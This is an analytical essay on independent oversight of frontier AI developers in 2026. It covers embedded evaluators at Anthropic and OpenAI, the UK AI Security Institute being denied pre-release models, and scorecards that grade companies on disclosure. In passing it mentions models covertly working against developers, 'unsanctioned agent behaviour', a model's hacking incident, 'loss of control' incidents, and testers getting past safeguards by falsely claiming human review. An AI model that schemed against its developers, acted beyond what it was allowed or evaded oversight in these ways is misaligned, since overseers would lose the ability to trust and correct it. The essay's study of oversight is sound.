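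In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and the four other signatories agreed to an independent external auditor or evaluator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". But an auditor who visits once a year might satisfy the accord and still fall far short of what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier.

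Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic also says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

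Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions.

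OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. METR will make two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If this is the run that OpenAI kept on hold until 28 August, METR may be able to check some of what the company has said about it.

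| | Exchange of tests, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI's pilot, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models already on sale | Risks, incidents and company practices | Specific questions about alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Access | Public API with some filters relaxed | Office, company hardware and most internal systems | Internal material chosen for each assessment |
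| Main limits | No view inside the company | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack, and restricted contact with staff |
| Publication | Both companies, after exchanging results | No veto, but narrow redactions | OpenAI redacts confidential material; assessors can disclose major redactions |

### Whether OpenAI's pilot meets the pledge

OpenAI says its assessors can use some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more access than evaluators have usually had, but most people wouldn't call it "employee-like".

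Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing." If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

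OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get a company statement about things they have learned informally. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before OpenAI had worked out whether it could provide it.

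In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. He finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies the accord. A company that has made a strong promise and a weaker one on the same subject can truthfully report keeping the weaker one, so an observer needs to check the original wording of both.

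Anthropic's arrangement has a clearer standard because the company said which employees it had in mind: its risk assessment teams. It still leaves out the model architecture, which some Anthropic employees can see. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company is giving the full employee-like access it promised, because even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect.

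### What an evaluator on the inside can establish

An evaluator inside the company can check promises that an API test cannot. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a company follows its own rules for testing models before its staff use them. A clean API test would leave that figure unchanged, but six evaluators working in the office might notice a breach 60% of the time. If a compliant company always gets a clean report, the evaluators' clean report has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and raises the observer's confidence to 85%.

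This depends on what the evaluators can publish. If the company could suppress half of the damaging findings, the public would hear of a breach only 30% of the time instead of 60%, and a clean report would raise confidence only to 77%. Letting the evaluators announce that the company has removed something makes up part of the difference, because readers then know that the report is incomplete. Limits on access have a similar effect. If the evaluators could speak only to employees chosen by the company, they might notice only 30% of breaches, which would also leave the observer's confidence at 77%.

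*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 report that also discussed safe-harbour rules, offers a scale for such differences. It defines an audit as outside verification that draws on deep, secure access to non-public information, and it sets out four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems over a limited period and has to take a good deal on trust. AAL-2 and AAL-3 each give the auditor more access than the level before and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

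By that definition, the 2025 exchange was hardly an audit, since the testers had almost no private information about the company. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report is closer to AAL-1. OpenAI's pilot also looks closest to AAL-1, because each assessor has a defined task and material selected for it, although the source code and training data go beyond what a basic audit might include. METR's position inside Anthropic probably belongs somewhat higher, since it is ongoing and covers the company's practices as well as its models. These placements are approximate because neither company has published enough detail to be precise.

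None of the arrangements is near AAL-4. Both companies decide which evaluators come in and which systems they can use, and a company that wanted to mislead them could keep evidence where they cannot see it. The promise of permanent access makes deception harder. A developer can hide problems during a three-week visit, but keeping its story consistent for a year, in front of people who share an office with its staff, would require many more employees to cooperate.

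### Money, independence and secrets

Evaluators need the companies' permission to do their work, and some may also need their money. METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive financially without any one company's cooperation. It would still lose access to that company, which could choose more agreeable evaluators next time if it selects its own.

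Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to call independent. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Clubic lists freedom from financial dependence among Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators. Accenture would have a lot to lose from a report that damaged Anthropic, even if Faculty's technical work is excellent. OpenAI's choices raise milder concerns. Apollo helped design the scheming tests that OpenAI used in the 2025 exchange, and Goodfire is something of a consultant, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

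Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Some critics instead compare the evaluators to accounting firms that had conflicts of interest with the companies they audited, and argue that only government regulation would solve the problem. Amodei now wants legislation too, and embedded evaluators are one of the five principles he proposes for it. A legal right of access would remove an evaluator's main reason to stay on good terms with the company.

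The companies' main worry is that their secrets will leak. Evaluators may work for several developers, and METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI. During the negotiations, the two companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. METR's team at Anthropic instead works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

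The worry is reasonable. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies would be an attractive target. Keeping evaluators to one company each would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also prevent them from comparing how companies handle the same problem.

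Secrecy causes the most trouble when the same fact matters both to competitors and to safety. A detail of how a company trained its model might be very valuable to a rival and also explain why the model hides its mistakes. The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

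Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. The terms Anthropic announced ten days later give METR most of what Amodei had promised, and one source said the company had become more open during the talks. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had always intended to offer these terms or gave way under pressure.

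### Matching a rival's pledge

Neither Altman's pledge nor Amodei's required anything of his company on the day he made it. OpenAI takes on the burden later, when it has to prepare systems, give up staff time and accept embarrassing findings. Amodei, however, made his pledge without knowing whether any competitor would accept the same burden.

An observer should learn more from a developer that volunteers such a pledge than from one that matches a rival's. Suppose that half of the developers that are serious about outside scrutiny would volunteer one, and only a tenth of the others would. An observer who was 70% confident that a developer was serious would be 92% confident after it volunteered. Once a rival has pledged, staying silent looks bad, so perhaps 95% of serious developers and 80% of the others would match it. Matching would raise the observer's confidence only from 70% to 73%.

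These figures are probably too favorable to Anthropic. The company had disclosed another hacking incident by one of its models the week before, a researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A less serious company in that position would also have had reasons to announce something reassuring.

A company's next step is far more informative. Suppose that within a few months, a serious developer would provide full access 40% of the time, a limited pilot 50% of the time and nothing 10% of the time, while the figures for an unserious developer would be 5%, 40% and 55%. Full access would raise the observer's confidence from 73% to 96%, and doing nothing would cut it to about 33%. A limited pilot like OpenAI's would raise it only to 78%, since both types of developer would often start that way. OpenAI also announced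 its pilot in the same week that California sued it over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, so it had a strong reason to announce something whatever its intentions.

A pledge can change what companies do even if it is weak evidence of their intentions. Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract employees and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. On this view, Altman's sincerity matters little if OpenAI now finds it awkward to offer less than Anthropic does. OpenAI admitted evaluators within nine weeks, although no law required it to, and its critics could use Altman's own words to argue that it should have gone further.

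The same pressure can also lead companies to offer less. If the public accepts OpenAI's narrower terms as fulfilling the pledge, Anthropic has less reason to keep offering more, and a company that has promised nothing can match the narrower terms. METR proposed a partial safeguard the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. If the assessors' reports list what each company refused to show them, readers can compare the two arrangements without relying on either company's description.

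## Models withheld from the UK's AI Security Institute

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own private evaluators in autumn 2026, but the White House apparently had a say in which governments could test their models. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI or explaining why. Observers could reasonably suspect that the company was hiding bad results. By the end of the month there was a much better explanation: the White House had asked developers to withhold new models until the US had reviewed them. If so, AISI's exclusion was little or no evidence about the model itself. The problem in a 2024 dispute was simpler, because nobody could find the text of the promise that companies had supposedly broken.

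### What companies promised in 2023

The UK launched the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced that governments and leading AI companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". In spring 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so, and that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without allowing time for British testing.

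Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Companies still share this concern. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of a patchwork of overlapping national tests, though it also quotes Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

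The public texts were vaguer than the accusation. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes leading AI companies as "agreeing to partner with the institute". In a separate statement, governments and companies recognised that both had a crucial role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. In 2024 AISI wrote that companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". None of these texts obliges a company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* describes the pledge as a commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give AISI pre-release access to their latest advanced models.

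Readers of the newsletter asked where such a commitment was written down. Its author found no published agreement and revised the opening paragraph to describe the evidence more clearly. The author still thought the companies had probably agreed to something verbally and broken the spirit of it, but accepted that they had not violated a specific written commitment. Another reader suggested that the agreement might have covered only a testing session at the summit, and the author conceded that, if so, nobody had broken it.

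The companies' replies were the best evidence that some agreement existed. A company accused of breaking a promise it never made would normally deny making it, and neither Clark nor Clegg did. But a company might also hold back a denial to avoid publicly contradicting a prime minister, so the lack of one is only moderate evidence.

The practical problem eased within months. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reports that the British and American institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model by November 2024. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute on testing. Access remained voluntary, however, and the next dispute was again about arrangements whose terms outsiders could not read.

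### American controls before September 2026

By June 2026, early access for AISI looked routine. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to a small group of cyber defenders, while Fable 5 is for the public.

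Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had banned non-US nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended access. The department lifted the ban on 30 June, but Mythos 5 went back only to US organisations the government had approved, while foreign partners waited, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

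OpenAI had a similar but milder experience, limiting the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request (AI Safety Newsletter, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. In September, there was therefore good reason to consider US government involvement as a possible explanation for a missing British test.

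### Mythos 5.1 and the first reports

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations, and AISI was not one of them. The Financial Times first reported the exclusion about a week after the launch. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and the company gave no reason. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Some in Whitehall suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

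Four of the usual reasons for silence could have applied:

- **Bad results.** AISI had recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public within weeks. A second unflattering report would have come at a bad moment.
- **Commercial secrecy.** Anthropic had secrets to protect, but it had also had them when it gave AISI earlier models.
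- **Lack of time.** Mythos 5.1 came less than three months after Mythos 5, so the schedule may have been tight. This is a harmless explanation, though, and Anthropic could easily have given it.
- **A government's instruction.** The June ban was a recent precedent, and a company under instruction might not feel free to say so.

An observer can put rough numbers on these explanations, though the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the observer treats the four explanations as exclusive and starts by giving each a 25% chance. The observer then estimates that bad results would lead to a missing test with no reason given 50% of the time, secrecy 10%, lack of time 20% and an instruction 60%. Dividing each estimate by the total of all four gives the updated probabilities. An instruction rises to 43% and bad results to 36%, while the two innocent business reasons, lack of time and secrecy,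 fall to 14% and 7%. Based on the silence alone, bad results, the suspicious explanation, were therefore nearly as likely as an instruction, the correct one.

Anthropic's launch announcement had already described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. tbreak, a technology site covering the United Arab Emirates, repeated the wording when telling readers there which of the new models they could use. If such wording would appear 80% of the time under an instruction and 20% of the time under the other explanations, the observer's belief in an instruction rises from 43% to 75%.

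The Cabinet Office replied to the reports by noting that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just before its release. A general American policy against sharing new models with Britain should have stopped that test too. The White House may have finished its own review of Astra in time, or asked only Anthropic, but either possibility makes the instruction a less simple explanation. If Astra's test had a 50% chance of happening under an instruction and a 90% chance otherwise, the probability of an instruction falls back to about 63%, and the probability that bad results were the reason rises again to 23%.

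Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, then wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. This ruled out the idea that the company had singled out AISI, perhaps in annoyance at its earlier findings. The statement otherwise mostly repeated the launch announcement, so an observer who had already counted the announcement as evidence should not count it twice. De Zoete also wrote that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

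Byrne himself met with unexplained silence from AISI. On 7 September he complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when Parliament was away. His letter (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) does not accuse AISI of hiding anything. Public bodies are often slow to reply, and companies can be too.

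### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for "every new frontier model".

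The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and Business Standard carried Bloomberg's article. Mint and many other outlets relayed Politico's story, so their coverage is not further confirmation. The administration official is the most valuable source because the administration made the request, while the British official may have known about it only second-hand.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and that OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The White House may therefore have made its request after 1 September, in which case something else kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The official's reference to a standing policy makes this less likely, but that policy is hard to reconcile with Astra's test unless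 the US had reviewed Astra first.

Suppose a report like Politico's had a 50% chance of appearing if an instruction explained the silence, and a 5% chance if something else did. The report would then raise the probability that an instruction was the explanation from about 63% to 94%. The probability that bad results were the explanation would fall to 4%, even though no one has seen good results, because an instruction would be enough to account for the silence.

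The request also seemed to affect newer models. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not be able to test them for the time being. The request is a more likely explanation than two rival companies both having developed something to hide from the same tester in the same month.

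### Restored access in October

In October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reinstated UK access to new AI models after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relayed the report. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but did not name the others.

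Argon is an odd model to offer as proof, because Google makes it and Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also announced that it was giving the US government early access, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, so a British test in October would have been consistent with the rule that the US gets access first. The White House might have dropped its request or finished its reviews. The public statements do not show which, and they do not establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

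The British government's silence adds to the difficulty. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so Narayan had no official loss to declare over. He acknowledged that the arrangement might not last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

On 1 October AISI published an account of recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. This made a fifth explanation possible, since a developer or a government might well hesitate to send a dangerous model to a tester that was still securing its systems. No report gives this as the reason.

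If the October news was twice as likely under an instruction as under the other explanations, it raises the probability that there was an instruction only from 94% to 97%.

| Explanation (all figures illustrative) | Silence alone | US-only wording | Astra tested | White House request | October reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 36% | 16% | 23% | 4% | 2% |
| Commercial secrecy | 7% | 3% | 5% | 1% | Under 1% |
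| Lack of time | 14% | 6% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| A government's instruction | 43% | 75% | 63% | 94% | 97% |

The equal starting weights matter less by the end than at the beginning. Someone who remembered the June ban might have started with a 50% probability of an instruction and divided the rest equally among the other explanations. They would have reached 83%, instead of 63%, before Politico published anything.

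### What American testers had

Anthropic had reportedly given Mythos 5.1 to American organisations similar to AISI. One of them is probably CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but the reports do not name it.

An agreement with CAISI can mean anything from deep access to an unreleased model to a joint project on test data. Anthropic had given CAISI released and unreleased models, along with documentation of known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms, according to Rozen and Godoy in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. CAISI's testers then got around Anthropic's safeguards with tricks such as claiming that a human had reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. Google DeepMind promised access to its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft promised to build shared datasets and testing procedures but did not specify any models, and xAI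 did not answer Reuters' questions.

If CAISI did test Mythos 5.1, that would be only weak evidence against the theory that Anthropic had bad results to hide. AISI publishes many of its findings, but CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments because administration officials told it to in June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A company that wanted to keep an embarrassing result from the public could therefore have shown the model to CAISI at little risk and avoided AISI.

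CAISI had also gone silent a month earlier, with no explanation at the time. The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the details had disappeared from the department's website within a week. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. In June, people familiar with the matter said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order. Until then, a reader might have guessed that a company had pulled out. As with Mythos 5.1, the explanation came weeks later from unnamed sources.

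By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Two former officials say in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If the US insists on reviewing every model first and leaves much of the work to CAISI, British testers could wait a long time. Other agencies may share the work. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* cites a report that the National Security Agency would help set and monitor the standards.

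### When someone else imposes the silence

A government's blanket instruction to withhold models makes silence uninformative, as does a developer's policy of never answering. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would do badly in AISI's tests. A developer free to choose would withhold a bad model half the time and a good one 10% of the time. If that developer withholds the model, the observer should raise the estimate that it is bad to 56%, whereas under a blanket instruction the estimate should stay at 20%.

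If a government has told the developer to withhold every model, the estimate stays at 20%. The instruction is no evidence that the model is safe, so an observer should be as worried about it as before.

Even the possibility of an instruction greatly weakens the inference. If the observer initially gives an instruction a 50% chance, the chance of AISI being left out is 75% for a bad model and 55% for a good one. The estimated probability that the model is bad then rises only to 25%. A careful reader should have held roughly this estimate in early September, before anyone had reported a White House request.

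Silence would again be evidence if the government's instruction depended on what it had found, though it would reflect the government's opinion of the model instead of the developer's. Suppose the government would block 90% of bad models and 30% of good ones. A blocked model would then have a 43% chance of being bad. The June ban may have depended on findings in this way, since Minval Politika reports that it followed the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards. The policy that the American official described in September applied to every new frontier model, so a block under it would not be evidence about any particular model.

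Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence of how much it valued outside testing. Politico described the White House's demand as a request, so Anthropic could in principle have refused. But the government had cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June, and almost any company in that position would have gone along. Anthropic had more freedom in how it explained its decision. It gave customers a substantial hint by saying that it was coordinating with the US government, but it left AISI's supporters and the press to work out the rest.

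### Evidence that would have settled it sooner

Published access terms would have helped most in 2024. If Anthropic had publicly agreed to give AISI each major model 30 days before release, anyone could have checked whether the release of Claude 3 broke that agreement. Terms written today should also cover government instructions. For example, a company could promise to notify AISI within a week if a third party's request prevented it from sharing a model. Failing to notify AISI would then breach the terms, even if withholding the model did not.

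A stated reason would have helped in September if someone could have checked it. If Anthropic had written that the US government wanted to review Mythos 5.1 first, journalists could have asked the White House the same day. An assurance that the decision had nothing to do with test results would have been much less useful, because a company with bad results could say the same.

The easiest remedy is to record which testers received each model and which did not. Outsiders had to wait for de Zoete's letter to learn that American institutes had access while every foreign institute went without. That pattern makes nationality the obvious explanation. If only AISI had gone without, the natural suspicion would have been a quarrel between AISI and Anthropic.

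The institutes could compile such a record without the companies' help. AISI belongs to an international network whose founding members include Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France, and on launch day the members could tell one another whether they had received the model. At a meeting in Seoul in July, delegates asked the US for earlier access to relevant government information before it imposed restrictions like those on Mythos again, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*.

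## Scorecards that count silence as failure

Journalists and officials took weeks to explain why one model had not reached AISI. Researchers who grade many companies on dozens of practices can't investigate every silence like that, so they need a rule for missing evidence. The simplest is to give a company no credit for anything it hasn't documented. This encourages companies to publish, but the score then depends on both what a company does and how much it discloses. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its promises, especially promises about security. Similarly, companies that answer questionnaires tend to get better grades partly because the graders reward answering.

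### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight pledges that the White House collected from 2023 onwards. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found documents in which it showed that it met the indicator, and 0 if they found no documents or only documents with too little evidence.

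They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17% in that category, with zeros for 11 of the 16 companies, but its detailed results give an average of 23% and ten zeros. The entire difference is due to Palantir, which gets zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results.

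### What a zero leaves open

A company that gets a zero for weight security may have no protection, excellent protection that it hasn't disclosed, or protection that it hasn't described specifically enough. Anthropic got a zero for limiting access to weights because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights. Adobe tests its Firefly image generator internally, but got a zero because the researchers couldn't tell which risks the tests covered.

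Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything, so a company could be keeping the other seven in private. A company may stay silent about its model weights for security reasons, and it may not be free to disclose what it has told a government. The indicator on sharing information with governments gives credit only if a company shares something that isn't public and also leaves public evidence that it did so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met this requirement, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI.

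The researchers defend their rule mainly as fair, because the companies made their pledges publicly, have spoken in favour of transparency, and control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Their best argument is that companies could say more without weakening their security, since at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights. A thief gains little from learning that a company has an insider-threat programme. But this argument shows only that companies ought to publish more, not what the silent ones are doing.

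A zero should worry an observer more when more of the companies that keep the promise would leave public evidence of it. Suppose a company always gets a zero for a promise it breaks, and the observer starts out 70% confident that the company keeps any given promise.

- **Insider threats.** If 80% of companies with a detection programme never mention it, a zero lowers the observer's confidence only to 65%.
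- **Bug bounties.** These are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, so a company that offers them wants people to know. If only 10% of such companies left no trace, a zero would lower confidence to 19%.
- **Published safety tests.** Here publishing is the promise itself. A zero is close to proof of a breach, unless the researchers missed the document.

The researchers may well have missed some, since they note that companies often withdraw documents or bury them deep in their websites. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the pledge about bounties. This especially surprised the researchers, because companies have every reason to advertise bounties. All these zeros still count equally in a company's total.

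Promises that don't apply to a company distort its score in a different way. Anthropic had no audio or image models, so it automatically got full marks on the pledge to watermark audio and images. Fourteen companies got full marks on that pledge, many for the same reason. But a company that hardly develops models could still get a zero for not explaining how it protects their weights.

### Who answered the Future of Life Institute

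Another way to deal with missing information is to ask for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. It also sends them a questionnaire about whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The table also includes the two previous editions, from July and December 2025. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

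| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No answer, 2.64 | Answered, 2.67 | Answered, 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Answered, 2.10 | Answered, 2.31 | Answered, 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | No answer, 1.76 | Answered, 2.08 | Answered, 2.01 |
| Meta | No answer, 1.06 | No answer, 1.10 | Answered, 1.32 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | Answered, 0.62 | Answered, 1.12 | Answered, 0.88 |
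| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No answer, 0.98 | No answer, 0.87 |
| xAI | Answered, 1.23 | Answered, 1.17 | No answer, 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No answer, 0.37 | No answer, 1.02 | No answer, 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No answer, 0.33 |

In July 2026, every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't. If answering had nothing to do with grades, the chance of the five respondents taking the top five places would have been one in 126. The same thing happened in December 2025, when the chance was one in 56. Companies with poor safety practices may be refusing to answer, but these results alone don't show that.

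The first column of the table contradicts this. Anthropic did not respond in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, but still came first. The four silent companies averaged 1.46 that month, compared with 1.32 for the three that answered. The clear division in July 2026 also depends on a gap of 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### Why respondents get better grades

Answering the questionnaire is one of the index's 37 indicators. It is one of ten in the section on information sharing, and the overall score is the average of six sections. If reviewers weighted those ten equally and gave an A for answering and an F for silence, answering would raise the overall score by 0.07, seven times the gap between Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

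The survey answers are also evidence for other indicators. For example, sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing. By July 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies, but Meta and Google DeepMind could get some credit for details they gave in the survey or in related documents.

If answering helped a lot, companies' scores should jump when they start. Anthropic and Google DeepMind started between July and December 2025, and their scores rose by an average of 0.18. Meta and DeepSeek stayed silent, and theirs rose by an average of 0.35. In the next edition, xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52, but DeepSeek, which had not answered in any of the three editions, lost 0.55. Meta started answering and gained 0.22, the only rise in that edition, but it had also published a more detailed safety framework. These changes don't suggest that answering has a large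 effect, but there are too few companies to rule out an effect, and the institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions.

The size of a company's safety team may explain more of the pattern, since a company with a big team has more good practices to report and more people to answer 35 questions. A comparison from outside the index also fits this explanation. In 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House pledges what they had done to keep them, and only Inflection did not reply. Wang and colleagues later scored the seven using company documents instead of the replies, and gave Inflection 37% and the others at least 67%. But Inflection is a single company, and it may say little to anyone.

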